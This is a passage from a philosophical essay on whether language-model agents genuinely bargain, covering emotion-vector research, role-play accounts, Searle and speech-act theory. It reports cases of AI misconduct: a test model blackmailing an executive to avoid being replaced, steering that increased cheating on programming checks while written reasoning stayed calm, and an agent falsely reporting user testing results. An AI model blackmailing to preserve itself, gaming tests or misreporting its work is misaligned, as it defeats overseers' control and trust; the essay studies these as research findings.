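The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. For each word, they extracted the pattern of activations characteristic of its stories, which they call an emotion vector.

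A vector found in this way might only respond to emotional vocabulary. To rule this out, the researchers wrote prompts that differed only in a single number. In one set, a user said they had taken a certain dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's answer, and the "calm" vector became less active. A researcher could run the same test on the head of engineering by lowering marketing's offer $2,000 at a time and measuring how the vectors' activity changes as the offer passes the limit.

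The researchers also tested the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. Some were appealing, such as "be trusted with something important to someone", and some were repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people of their savings. The activity of the emotion vectors strongly predicted the model's choices, and it tended to prefer activities that raised the vectors for pleasant emotions. The researchers then used a technique called steering, in which they added a vector to the model's activations while it read an option. When they added the vector for a pleasant emotion, the model became more likely to choose that option.

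Nash's theory also starts from choices between pairs, but the pairs must include gambles as well as certain outcomes. The steering result suggests where such preferences may come from. In this model, a state that represents a pleasant emotion pushes choices towards an option, much as the prospect of pleasure does in people. The experiment can't show whether the model enjoys anything, which matters to someone who holds the pleasure theory of desire.

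The blackmail test is closer to bargaining. The researchers had the model play Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that it is about to be replaced by another AI system and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does.

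The "desperate" vector first became active while the model read the officer's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again as the model worked out Alex's reply, noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. It fell once Alex returned to ordinary emails. The researchers then steered the model to test whether this activity contributed to the decision. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, one response read, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Adding "calm" made blackmail less frequent, and adding "desperate" made it more frequent.

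A threat is a bargaining move, and Schelling treated it as one of the main ones. Alex offers to keep quiet about an affair in exchange for not being replaced, which gives it leverage only while the affair is secret. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to bargain with. Frank's theory was that a reputation for anger can make a threat believable. It doesn't follow that more anger is always better, and people also ruin their own bargaining positions by losing their tempers.

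In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, though it could cheat to pass the automatic checks. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure and fell when a cheat worked, and steering with the vector increased cheating. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The state changed what the model did without appearing in what it wrote, which is evidence against the view that emotion in a language model is only emotional text. Engineering could likewise write that its team is furious without being in any such state, or write a polite message while influenced by one.

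The results have two limits that matter for the budget case. Steering shows that a vector can change a decision, but not how much the vector contributes without steering. The vectors also track whichever character's emotions are relevant at that point in the text. When Claude writes a story, they track the feelings of the character in the story, and in the blackmail test the "desperate" vector was active for the officer before it was active for Alex. A researcher who saw that vector rise in the budget talks would have to check whether it reflected engineering's position or marketing's latest plea.

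The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, rather than tracking a mood over time. For the engineering agent to resent a broken promise next week, the promise must be in its history, so that reading about it can produce the resentment again. Human desires can also lie dormant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ben, who wants new skates for months but seldom thinks about them. Unlike Ben's desire, which persists somewhere in his brain, the agent's persists in a text file.

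Anthropic draws no conclusion about whether the model feels anything, but compares it to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance. Claude's representation of desperation affected whether Alex made a threat, and to that extent it was a functional motive. A sceptic can accept every result and still say, perhaps correctly, that Claude represents desperation without being desperate.

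### Agents told to be angry

Other researchers have studied emotion in negotiating agents more directly, by telling the agents what to feel. In *Deal Me Maybe*, a buyer and a seller haggled over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. A prompt assigned each agent anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or no emotion, for 36 combinations in all. The five models tested, all now old, included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In half the talks, the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price. In the other half, it was 20% below what the seller had paid, so any deal would either exceed the buyer's budget or lose the seller money.

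Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of their talks, buyers with no assigned emotion in 15.33% and happy buyers in 28.91%. If all these deals came from the half of talks in which a deal was possible, happy buyers reached a deal in about 58% of those talks and angry buyers in less than 1%. Yet sellers lowered their prices almost three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones. Anger drew concessions, as it did in the Amsterdam experiments, but the angry buyers hardly ever accepted them. Among buyers who made deals, happy ones paid about 10% less than the retail price and fearful ones about 17% less.

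An angry buyer that has plenty of money but walks away from a falling price fails at its stated goal of buying cheaply. A person in a rage might do the same. But the agent had been told to exhibit anger throughout the conversation, and the instructions for anger included responding firmly. Its refusals may show only that it followed instructions, just as an actor who storms out because the script says so may not be angry. The researchers got similar results when they gave the agent only the name of the emotion, so the instruction to respond firmly can't be the whole explanation. But a model trained on human writing has already learned how angry customers behave, and it may still be imitating them.

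In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and had the agent choose which emotion to show. They studied negotiations about debt collection, disaster rescue, surgery scheduling and students' sleep. For each topic, they recorded 8,000 negotiations in which one side showed emotions picked at random from 28 labels. From these records, one program learned which emotion to show at each point, and a small language model learned how to express it. The agent did substantially worse overall when they removed the choice of emotion from both training and use.

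The program learned its choices from a score based on how the bargaining went. For each turn, the score takes the other side's movement towards the agent's target, subtracts the agent's own retreat from it, and divides both by the gap at the start. Applied to the budget case, suppose engineering's target is $65,000 and marketing's opening demand would leave it $40,000, a gap of $25,000. Marketing then gives up $15,000 and engineering gives up $8,000, so the turn is worth

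(15,000 − 8,000) / 25,000 = 0.28

before a weight that shrinks as the talks go on. A final agreement adds 2 points and a breakdown takes 2 away.

This score doesn't reward anger for its own sake. If the finished agent wants anything, it wants the other side to concede, and it displays anger when that has tended to work. This is nearly the reverse of Frank's account, in which anger is useful because people can't turn it on and off when it suits them. An opponent who knew how Long and colleagues had trained the agent would have good reason to ignore its outbursts.

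An instructed emotion is therefore weaker evidence of a motive than an internal state that arises from the situation. Nobody told Alex to be desperate, but the relevant vector rose as the model reasoned about how little time Alex had left and decided on blackmail. Steering the same vector changed how often the model made the threat, which suggests that the rise was not just a by-product of the decision. The vector also rose without steering, so the researchers did not have to induce the emotion, unlike the anger in *Deal Me Maybe*.

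The two kinds of experiment overlap, because a prompt can also change what happens inside a model. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found emotion-related features in a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by giving it the same task with different emotional labels and comparing its activations. They then steered those features without changing the prompt and found effects on reasoning, safety and the way an agent plans. In tasks with several steps, the effects built up from one decision to the next. So an agent told to be angry may well have an internal state that makes it more likely to refuse, but the deal rates alone can't show whether it does.

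### Is an unfelt motive a motive?

Some philosophers, including Strawson, would say that none of these states could amount to wanting anything, however they arise. Strawson holds that a desire has to be about something, such as sunshine or a budget, and that nothing in an unconscious system is about anything. On this view, the number in engineering's prompt is about money for the people who read it, but the system itself has only electrical states that cause other electrical states.

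Many people think that something goes wrong for Nora when she doesn't get her tea, but that when a system with no feelings fails to reach the state it was heading for, nothing goes wrong for anyone unless a person was relying on it. The system's failure is then like a boulder lodging halfway down a hill, which is no disappointment to the boulder. If wanting something means that it matters to the one who wants it, an unfelt motive only resembles a want from the outside. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* makes the related objection that Dennett's approach attributes mental states to AI systems too freely.

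The familiar examples of unfelt wants do not fully settle whether wanting requires feeling. Ben wants skates even while he is asleep, so a want needn't be felt at every moment. Some philosophers reply that Ben asleep has only a tendency to produce desires, and that real desires are conscious. But when Nora notices a new tin in her boyfriend's kitchen, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to know what tea he had, though she wasn't thinking about it. If that was only a tendency, then tendencies explain much of what people normally attribute to wants.

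Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a different example. If an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly come to know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Governments would presumably start negotiating at once, trying to learn what the aliens wanted and what they would refuse, without waiting to find out whether the aliens felt anything. A sceptic can say that the governments would be assuming consciousness without noticing it. But if the aliens turned out to feel nothing, it would be odd to say that no treaty had ever been negotiated.

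The sceptic may still reasonably keep the word "want" for felt wants, in which case Engineering would have at most quasi-desires or functional motives. But that choice of words doesn't establish premise 3, because the sceptic must still explain why bargaining needs felt wants. The thought about Nora's tea is a good reason to think that an unfeeling agent can't be harmed by a bad deal, but a much weaker reason to think that it can't hold out for a better one.

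Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, and no available test can settle the question. A model's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned how to describe feelings from people and developers then trained it in how to talk about itself. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* discusses an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who warns that millions of users will soon wrongly attribute consciousness to AI systems. Birch also thinks that models might have some alien form of consciousness, and that current methods of detecting it are too immature for a confident answer.

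Even a reliable test for consciousness would not fully answer the question, because if Claude were conscious, its feelings might not match the emotions its vectors represent. An actor playing a ruined man may be enjoying himself. When the "desperate" vector rose as Alex ran out of time, Claude may have felt desperation, something people have no word for, or nothing.

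## Simulated bargaining and real bargaining

Without appealing to feelings, a sceptic can argue that the company is a simulation, so a negotiation inside it is only simulated, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. The philosopher John Searle made the storm comparison in his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which also introduced the Chinese room.

### The room and the storm

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, but Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more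 than he does in the room, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Some critics think his head would then contain a second mind that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera, which would connect its symbols to things. Searle replied that the camera would only supply more symbols. Others proposed a program that copies, neuron by neuron, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in water pipes laid out like the neurons, and argued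 that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about all of these replies.

Searle wrote near the end of the article that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and asked why a simulation of understanding would understand anything. Critics answered that it depends on what the computer simulates. A program that simulates a clerk adding 27 and 15 produces 42, and anyone who needs the total can use it. Searle thought of understanding as a biological process, like the production of milk. Daniel Dennett objected that a brain controls a body rather than making a substance as a gland does, and that a program that did the brain's job would really be controlling the body. The rainstorm comparison supports Searle's view only if understanding is more like rain than like a sum, and his argument for that is the Chinese room.

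Searle later argued that a calculator adds only from the point of view of people who interpret its symbols as numbers. By the same reasoning, "$43,000" would be an offer only for the researcher who reads the transcript. The position is consistent, but few people who deny that agents bargain would also want to deny that calculators add.

Bargaining looks more like addition, which a simulation can actually perform, than like rain, which it can only represent. Offers, replies and refusals are pieces of information, and one agent can send them to another inside a simulation as well as outside it. The usual effects of bargaining are more like rain. When the two department heads settle on $43,000 and $57,000, a record changes, but nobody books an advertisement or loses a job. Similarly, a Monopoly player who trades two stations for a street has bargained but doesn't own a real street.

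The Chinese room can be made to haggle. Suppose the slips concern a load of tea, and the rulebook forbids accepting a price above 800 yuan. A merchant outside starts at 1,000 and, after several refusals, sells for 780. The man in the room doesn't know he has been haggling, but it would be strange to say the merchant only imagined a negotiation, since he lowered his price in response to refusals that depended on somebody's limit. The obvious explanation is that the room's owner bargained through it. If the merchant is replaced by a second room and neither room has an owner, that explanation fails, and this is roughly the situation in the budget case.

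"Simulated negotiation" can also mean a transcript written to fit an outcome that has already been calculated. Nash's formula gives engineering $57,500 without anyone making an offer, and a program could calculate that figure and then write a conversation that arrives at it. The transcript would portray a negotiation, as a novel can, but no negotiation would have taken place. Whether the agents in a simulated company negotiate therefore depends more on how the software produces the conversation than on whether the company is real.

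### Models as role-players

The most influential account of agents as characters that a model plays is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). They point out that a chatbot's prompt resembles the opening of a play. It describes a character and supplies some sample dialogue, and the model continues in the way its training text makes most plausible. They suggest calling this role-play, so that people can discuss a character's beliefs and goals without attributing them to the model. In their view, the model has no true self behind the characters.

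Shanahan and colleagues also explain where the comparison with an actor fails. An actor studies one character in advance, whereas only the text so far determines a model's character. Many different characters could have produced that text, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives consistent answers without having picked one, then names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object.

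Suppose a researcher tells an agent to decide privately on the least it would accept, but gives it no figure and nowhere to write one down. When the agent later insists that $50,000 is its absolute minimum, it may have just made up the figure, like the object in the game, and a second run from the same point might produce $46,000. If so, the agent has no limit to protect, and its firmness is only part of the role it is playing. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix, for example by letting the agent record its choice in a hidden monologue. In the budget case, the limits are in the prompts from the start.

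They compare a model to a performer in improvised theatre. Two improvisers playing a couple who haggle over a carpet respond to each other, and neither knows how the scene will end. But both want a good scene, so the buyer will pay triple if that is the funniest outcome. Agents that treated a budget round this way would meet the condition that each side responds to the other, but not the condition that each side has its own ends.

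However, role-play can have real effects. Shanahan and colleagues imagine an agent prompted to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the agent has to mislead the first buyer about age and the second about mileage. If it does this well with real customers, they overpay. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-played actions affect the world, the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that plays such an agent begins to look "a little moot". For some activities, playing the part well enough is the same as doing the activity. Someone who poses as a waiter and brings people their dinners has waited on them, though someone who poses as a surgeon and only mimes an operation hasn't operated.

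In their 2023 paper, Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, and said that further training might blur the line between the model and its characters. They also stated that no conscious entity is present, though no one can show this. In a follow-up, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan uses Wittgenstein's later philosophy to consider whether it could ever make sense to talk about consciousness in such role-players. The 2023 paper took no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. In experiments with emotion vectors, Anthropic has since found that Claude represents a character's emotions and that these representations affect what the character does, which is more than the word "portrayal" suggests.

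### One author or two agents

A novelist who writes a quarrel over a will knows what every heir wants and how the quarrel has to end. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how much this knowledge matters for language models. They used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, which are now very old, so the figures are of historical interest, but the design is the clearest available for distinguishing writing a negotiation from taking part in one.

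They used Sotopia, a set of 90 social situations and 40 invented characters with private goals. In one situation, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100 and the other character's goal is to get it for $80. The researchers ran every situation in three ways:

- In "script" mode, a single model saw both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation at once.
- In "agents" mode, each character had its own model, which saw only that character's information, and the two took turns.
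- In "mindreaders" mode, the characters again had separate models, but each could also see the other's goal.

Each model produced 450 conversations in each mode, and GPT-4 gave each one a score from 0 to 10 for how far the characters had achieved their goals. Scripts scored significantly higher than conversations between separate agents. People also found the scripts more natural, partly because the separate agents talked too much.

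Missing information explains part of the gap. In a task where two strangers at a party try to find a mutual friend, mindreaders did about as well as scripts. The scripts did well because they used information the characters didn't have. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a scripted conversation, as if the characters had guessed it, compared with 39% for separate agents.

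When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, however, the mindreaders did significantly worse than the scripts. They had the same information but no common author. The scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for conversations between separate agents, which tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. The scripts were more successful by the researchers' measure, but the separate agents' conversations are better evidence of negotiation. Negotiating requires being able to refuse, and a character can't refuse if its author has already decided on a sale. Some of the refusals may just have been poor bargaining, though. The characters had target prices rather than firm limits, so it is hard to say which sales should have gone through.

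Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on scripts and had it play the characters separately. It now reached a deal in 93% of the talks. So two separate models with private goals can still behave like characters in a story with a happy ending if they were trained on such stories. Agents need separate prompts to negotiate with each other, but separate prompts don't guarantee that they will.

Readers often can't tell which method a simulation used. Zhou and colleagues had to read Smallville's code to learn how its residents talked to each other, and found that in the original version one model wrote both sides. The resident who planned the Valentine's party still had its own goal and memories. But if the same model wrote the invitation and the reply, the neighbours' willingness to come may be weak evidence about the neighbours. The "budget negotiation" in Zhu and colleagues' simulated software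 company raises a similar doubt.

Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Minds*, revisited the comparison using a newer model, GPT-4o, and situations adapted from Sotopia. Their agents had to infer what the other character believed, wanted, intended and felt before each reply. With this help, separate agents did better than scripts on some measures of dialogue quality, but scripts still did better on achieving the characters' goals.

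Current models have not been short of information in every test, and more of it can make them agree less. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, bargain as separate buyers and sellers, each with instructions to maximise its own gain. Some pairs learned only whether a mutually profitable price existed. Others learned both the seller's cost and the buyer's value, as a script's author would. The researchers scored each deal with a version of Nash's product:

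4 × (buyer's gain × seller's gain) / (total gain)²

An equal split scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. In the budget case, the invented settlement gives the heads gains of 8 and 7 out of 15, so it scores 4 × 56 / 225, or about 0.996. A split of 14 and 1 would score about 0.25.

In talks of up to six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. A single author who knew both figures could have written an equal split every time, and would have had no reason to let the talks collapse. In some exchanges of goods, too, an agent that knew exactly how much the other side valued each good could demand terms that were better for itself and worse for the pair. In one exchange between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents, knowing only the other's ranking of the goods led to a swap of two units for two, which produced the largest possible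 joint gain. With exact values, one agent got two units for one, and the joint gain fell by a quarter. Erdogan and colleagues didn't compare agents with scripts, so this doesn't replicate the 2024 experiment, but it does show separate agents using the same information against each other, which a single author writing both sides has no need to do.

There are reasons to expect separate agents to negotiate badly, though they would still be negotiating. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) found that agents with little supporting software often produced fluent dialogue that failed as a simulation, because they lost track of the roles, deadlines, commitments and recognisable end that human encounters have. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools but struggle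 when the other is a lasting peer with its own goals, as the other side of a negotiation always is.

### From an imaginary firm to real goods

Nobody owns the $100,000 in the budget case, but HurumoAI is a real start-up, which the journalist Evan Ratliff founded in 2025 with agents as his colleagues. Ratliff wrote in *Wired* that the agent acting as chief technology officer phoned him to say that user testing had finished and performance on mobile phones was up 40%. There had been no user testing, and the company had no development team.

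Suppose this agent had asked for a larger budget and offered two weeks of its developers' time in return. Ratliff would have had a real stake, because the money was his. But the other side would still have been bargaining for the time of developers who didn't exist, just as in the imaginary firm.

Project Deal had real owners and real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat service. They did not consult their owners, even to confirm a sale. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

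Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. When Opus sold an item in one mixed run and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a sizeable difference given the median price of $12 across all the runs. Anthropic's main evidence about which model bargains better therefore comes from the mixed runs, whose deals were not carried out.

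The owners mostly did not notice the difference, so people can evidently have something at stake in a negotiation and lose part of it without feeling the loss. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

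The asking prices that owners gave Claude affected the deals, but the negotiating style they requested had no clear effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, aggression made no significant difference. Some agents also misjudged what their owners needed, including one that bought a man the same model of snowboard he already had.

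Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves. For any two of these books, the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and much less because of how they traded.

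Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French press report, gives the number of participants as 201. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless. The others were told to also make sure everybody went home with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Ruthlessness gained an agent's owner only 0.02 points. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report, gives the scale as 0 to 1 and reports that replacing Haiku with Opus gained six times as much as ruthlessness did. The score was based on Claude's own ranking of the books, so it measures how well an agent got what it thought its owner wanted. This could be quite far from what the owner actually wanted, because Claude's rankings agreed with the owners' only 61% of the time.

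### Whose negotiation it is

One participant in Project Deal, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for around $75, Rowan's agent, in character, complained of holes in his boots, wiped away a tear and offered $55. They agreed on $65. In another run where Haiku was selling, the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

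The role-play account describes this conversation well, but the cowboy can hardly be the one buying a bike, since he doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.5 isn't a good candidate either, because it also wrote the seller's messages and would have been bargaining with itself. If the sale goes ahead, Rowan pays and gets the bike, so the deal is Rowan's. But Rowan took no part in the haggling and learned the price afterwards. The offers came from what Chalmers would call a quasi-agent, here the model running with Rowan's instructions and that conversation's history.

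One party can therefore negotiate while another is bound by the result, as when a lawyer settles a case for a client. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents both as acting on behalf of human principals and as market participants that can negotiate directly. Only the principal has a settled legal status. Clubic notes that a French mandate gives another *person* the power to act in one's name, and an AI agent isn't a person. Citing the *Financial Times*, it reports that Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out their agent's task and the rules it must follow.

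In the budget case, the two agents make the bargaining moves, but nobody has a stake in the result. The researcher wrote both prompts, but if she counted as the party, she would be bargaining with herself. A person who plays chess against themselves knows both sides' plans, whereas neither agent here has access to the other's limit.

Two odd episodes from Project Deal test this division. Mikaela told her agent that it could buy something for itself for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, offered $3, and told the seller's agent that they were a gift to itself. The agent was supposed to own what it bargained for. In practice the money came out of Mikaela's budget, and Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf. Whether Claude gained anything depends on whether it can want or enjoy things, but the agent could haggle without anyone settling that question.

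In the other episode, one agent offered a free day with its owner's dog, and the agent that replied apologised for its delay, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human online. The move was fictional, but the two agents still agreed on an outing, and the people and the dog went.

Project Deal also comes close to testing whether agents behave differently when their principal has something to gain. Anthropic honoured the deals from one all-Opus run and included a second, with the same people, goods, model and interviews, to collect more data. It never intended to exchange goods based on the second run. As with the researcher's sealed envelope, it would be odd to say that only the agents in the honoured run negotiated. The same applies to Project Swap, where Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times and no books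 changed hands.

The lack of a principal is less decisive than it looks, because only some acts depend on who or what stands behind them. A couple who say their vows at a wedding rehearsal aren't married yet, but a choir at a rehearsal is singing. Negotiation seems to include both kinds of act. Agents can search for terms, by making offers and turning them down, whether or not anyone will carry out the result. Concluding a sale, however, depends on who stands behind the words. On this view, adding a principal changes what an agreement accomplishes and who can complain if it is a bad one, but the agents are haggling either way.

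A better comparison for the duplicate run may be a couple whose celebrant, unknown to them, has no licence. They weren't rehearsing, even though the ceremony didn't marry them. How far this applies to the budget case depends partly on the prompts. If the heads' instructions present the $100,000 as real money, the agents are in the couple's position. If a model recognises that the company is a test and stops protecting its limit because nothing depends on it, the talks have become a rehearsal, and perhaps not a serious one.

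## Offers and promises made by a language model

The budget talks ended when marketing agreed to $43,000 plus a week of a developer's time, and engineering confirmed. If two people had sent those last messages, the messages would have created the deal as well as described it, and a department head who ignored it in March would have broken her word. Much of negotiating consists of making commitments like these. A sceptic could therefore grant that the agents have limits and protect them, and still doubt that a language model commits to anything when it writes "I accept".

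### Saying and doing

Accepting and promising are speech acts. As a first approximation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines speech acts as acts a person can perform by saying they are doing so. A person can resign by saying "I resign", but can't convince someone just by saying "I convince you".

In *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1962) gave the example of saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." Saying this in the right circumstances makes a bet rather than reporting one, and the sentence is neither true nor false. Somebody has to take the bet, just as the person who names a ship must be the one appointed to name it.

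Someone who promises with no intention of keeping the promise still promises, but in bad faith. Austin rejected the idea that the real promise happens in the mind and the words only report it, and he preferred the saying that our word is our bond. He objected partly because, if promises were inward acts, anyone could escape one by claiming that the inward part was missing. In a play by Euripides, Hippolytus says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not, and a bigamist could explain away "I do" in the same way.

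EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin*, a summary of the book, explains Austin's distinction between misfires and abuses. An act misfires, and is void, if the circumstances are wrong. A speaker who lacks the thoughts, feelings or intentions that the procedure calls for abuses the procedure, but the act still counts. A sceptic who thinks an agent's "I accept" is void therefore has to show that it misfires, because a missing feeling would only make it an abuse.

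### Searle's conditions for a promise

In *What Is a Speech Act?* (1965), Searle tried to state exactly what promising requires. He began with sincere promises and gave these conditions, among others:

- Speaker and hearer both know the language and are conscious of what they are doing. Neither is under duress, joking or acting in a play.
- The speaker's words express a proposition about a future act of the speaker's own.
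- The hearer would prefer the speaker to do it, and the speaker believes this.
- It isn't obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway.
- The speaker intends to do it.
- The speaker intends the words to create an obligation to do it.
- The speaker intends the hearer to recognise those two intentions from what the words conventionally mean.

Searle later loosened the condition that a speaker must intend to do the promised act, so that insincere promises would count too. The speaker need only take responsibility for having the intention. This change seems right, because the victim of a swindler should be able to complain of a broken promise. Some philosophers think Searle should have kept the original condition, under which a speaker who doesn't intend to do the act hasn't made a promise.

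None of these conditions requires an emotion. A head of engineering who dislikes marketing and doesn't care about the spring launch can promise the developer as firmly as a friendly one. Other conditions give the sceptic more support. Searle required speakers to be conscious of what they are doing, but he listed this with conditions such as not having laryngitis, so he may only have meant to exclude people talking in their sleep. He also excluded actors, which may rule out an agent that plays a head of engineering. He called the intention to take on an obligation the essential condition of promising, and language models fail it if they can't intend anything.

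### The case against machine speech acts

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite the philosopher Reto Gubelmann among those who argue that language models are not speakers, however good their sentences are. Gubelmann argues that a speaker must be able to perform speech acts, that performing one requires intentions, and that language models have none.

It is easy to accept that speech acts require intentions. If a tortoise crossing a beach happened to scratch good advice into the sand, it would not have advised anyone. The dispute is about whether models have intentions, and Gubelmann proposes a test. If a chatbot with intentions gave bad advice on hunting deer, there would be a difference between malfunctioning and deliberately misleading the hunter, perhaps to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks this distinction makes no sense for current models.

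It does seem to make sense to ask why a negotiating agent acts as it does. An engineering agent that reopens a settled point may have lost a message or have instructions to stall, and a researcher could find out which by restoring the message. Gubelmann would reply that stalling is the prompt writer's goal, not the agent's own. On this view, which draws on Kant, even a bacterium has a goal of its own because it must maintain itself to remain an organism. A language model, like a watch, serves only its maker's purpose, although Gubelmann allows that the way models organise themselves in training might be a first step towards non-biological speakers.

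A diplomat's instructions also come from outside, and a diplomat who says "we accept 45,000 tonnes" has accepted. Gubelmann can answer that the diplomat is a living being with other goals. Though true, those goals don't explain the acceptance, which follows from the instructions. It is hard to see why a speaker would need a drive to stay alive for those words to count as an acceptance.

In *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, Rosen and Dale (2024) argue that models lack intentions because they learn to predict the next word, whereas children learn to talk in order to get things. Rosen and Dale think that rewarding a model for replies people like doesn't change this, since it still produces one likely word after another. That describes the model's output but not what the training selected for. The agent in *EmoDistill* learned which emotions to show from how far the other side then conceded,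 which is fairly close to learning to talk in order to get things.

Rosen and Dale's experiment doesn't test whether a language model has intent. They took 179 comments from Reddit forums about *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and dogs, along with 4,045 replies by people, and had GPT-3.5 write 537 more replies. They then measured how much of each comment's content could be recovered from the reply. GPT-3.5's replies stayed closer to the comments than people's did, by 2.71 bits of information after allowing for other factors. Rosen and Dale interpret the gap as the contribution of human intent, which works only if the model has no intent. They also mention other possible causes, such as people replying only when they have something to add.

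### Speaking by degrees

Williams and Bayne take a position in between, though they discuss assertion (stating that something is so) rather than promising. Chatbots do much of what people do when they assert things. They give reasons when challenged, withdraw claims that turn out to be wrong, and switch between stating facts and making up stories. Williams and Bayne also consider four objections to the view that chatbots make assertions.

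One objection is that chatbots don't understand what they write. Williams and Bayne answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that a blind person partly understands "red". Another objection is that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which researchers found patterns inside models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting those patterns made the models treat false statements as true. Other researchers found states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by changing them. These states work somewhat like intentions, but promising requires an intention to put oneself under an obligation, which is much more complex than an intention to translate a word.

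The third objection is that speakers must be able to think about what their hearers think. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) defends a version of it, arguing that models can't learn causal relations and so can't understand how beliefs lead people to act. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that the models of their time were unreliable at reasoning about what others think, but reply that toddlers are too, and that adults often use cruder shortcuts in conversation.

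The last objection comes from the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that something can make assertions only if others can sanction it. People must be able to keep track of its credibility, it must respond to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints but is not harmed by a bad reputation. They think chatbots also fail the last condition, and that meeting it would probably require consciousness or caring about something.

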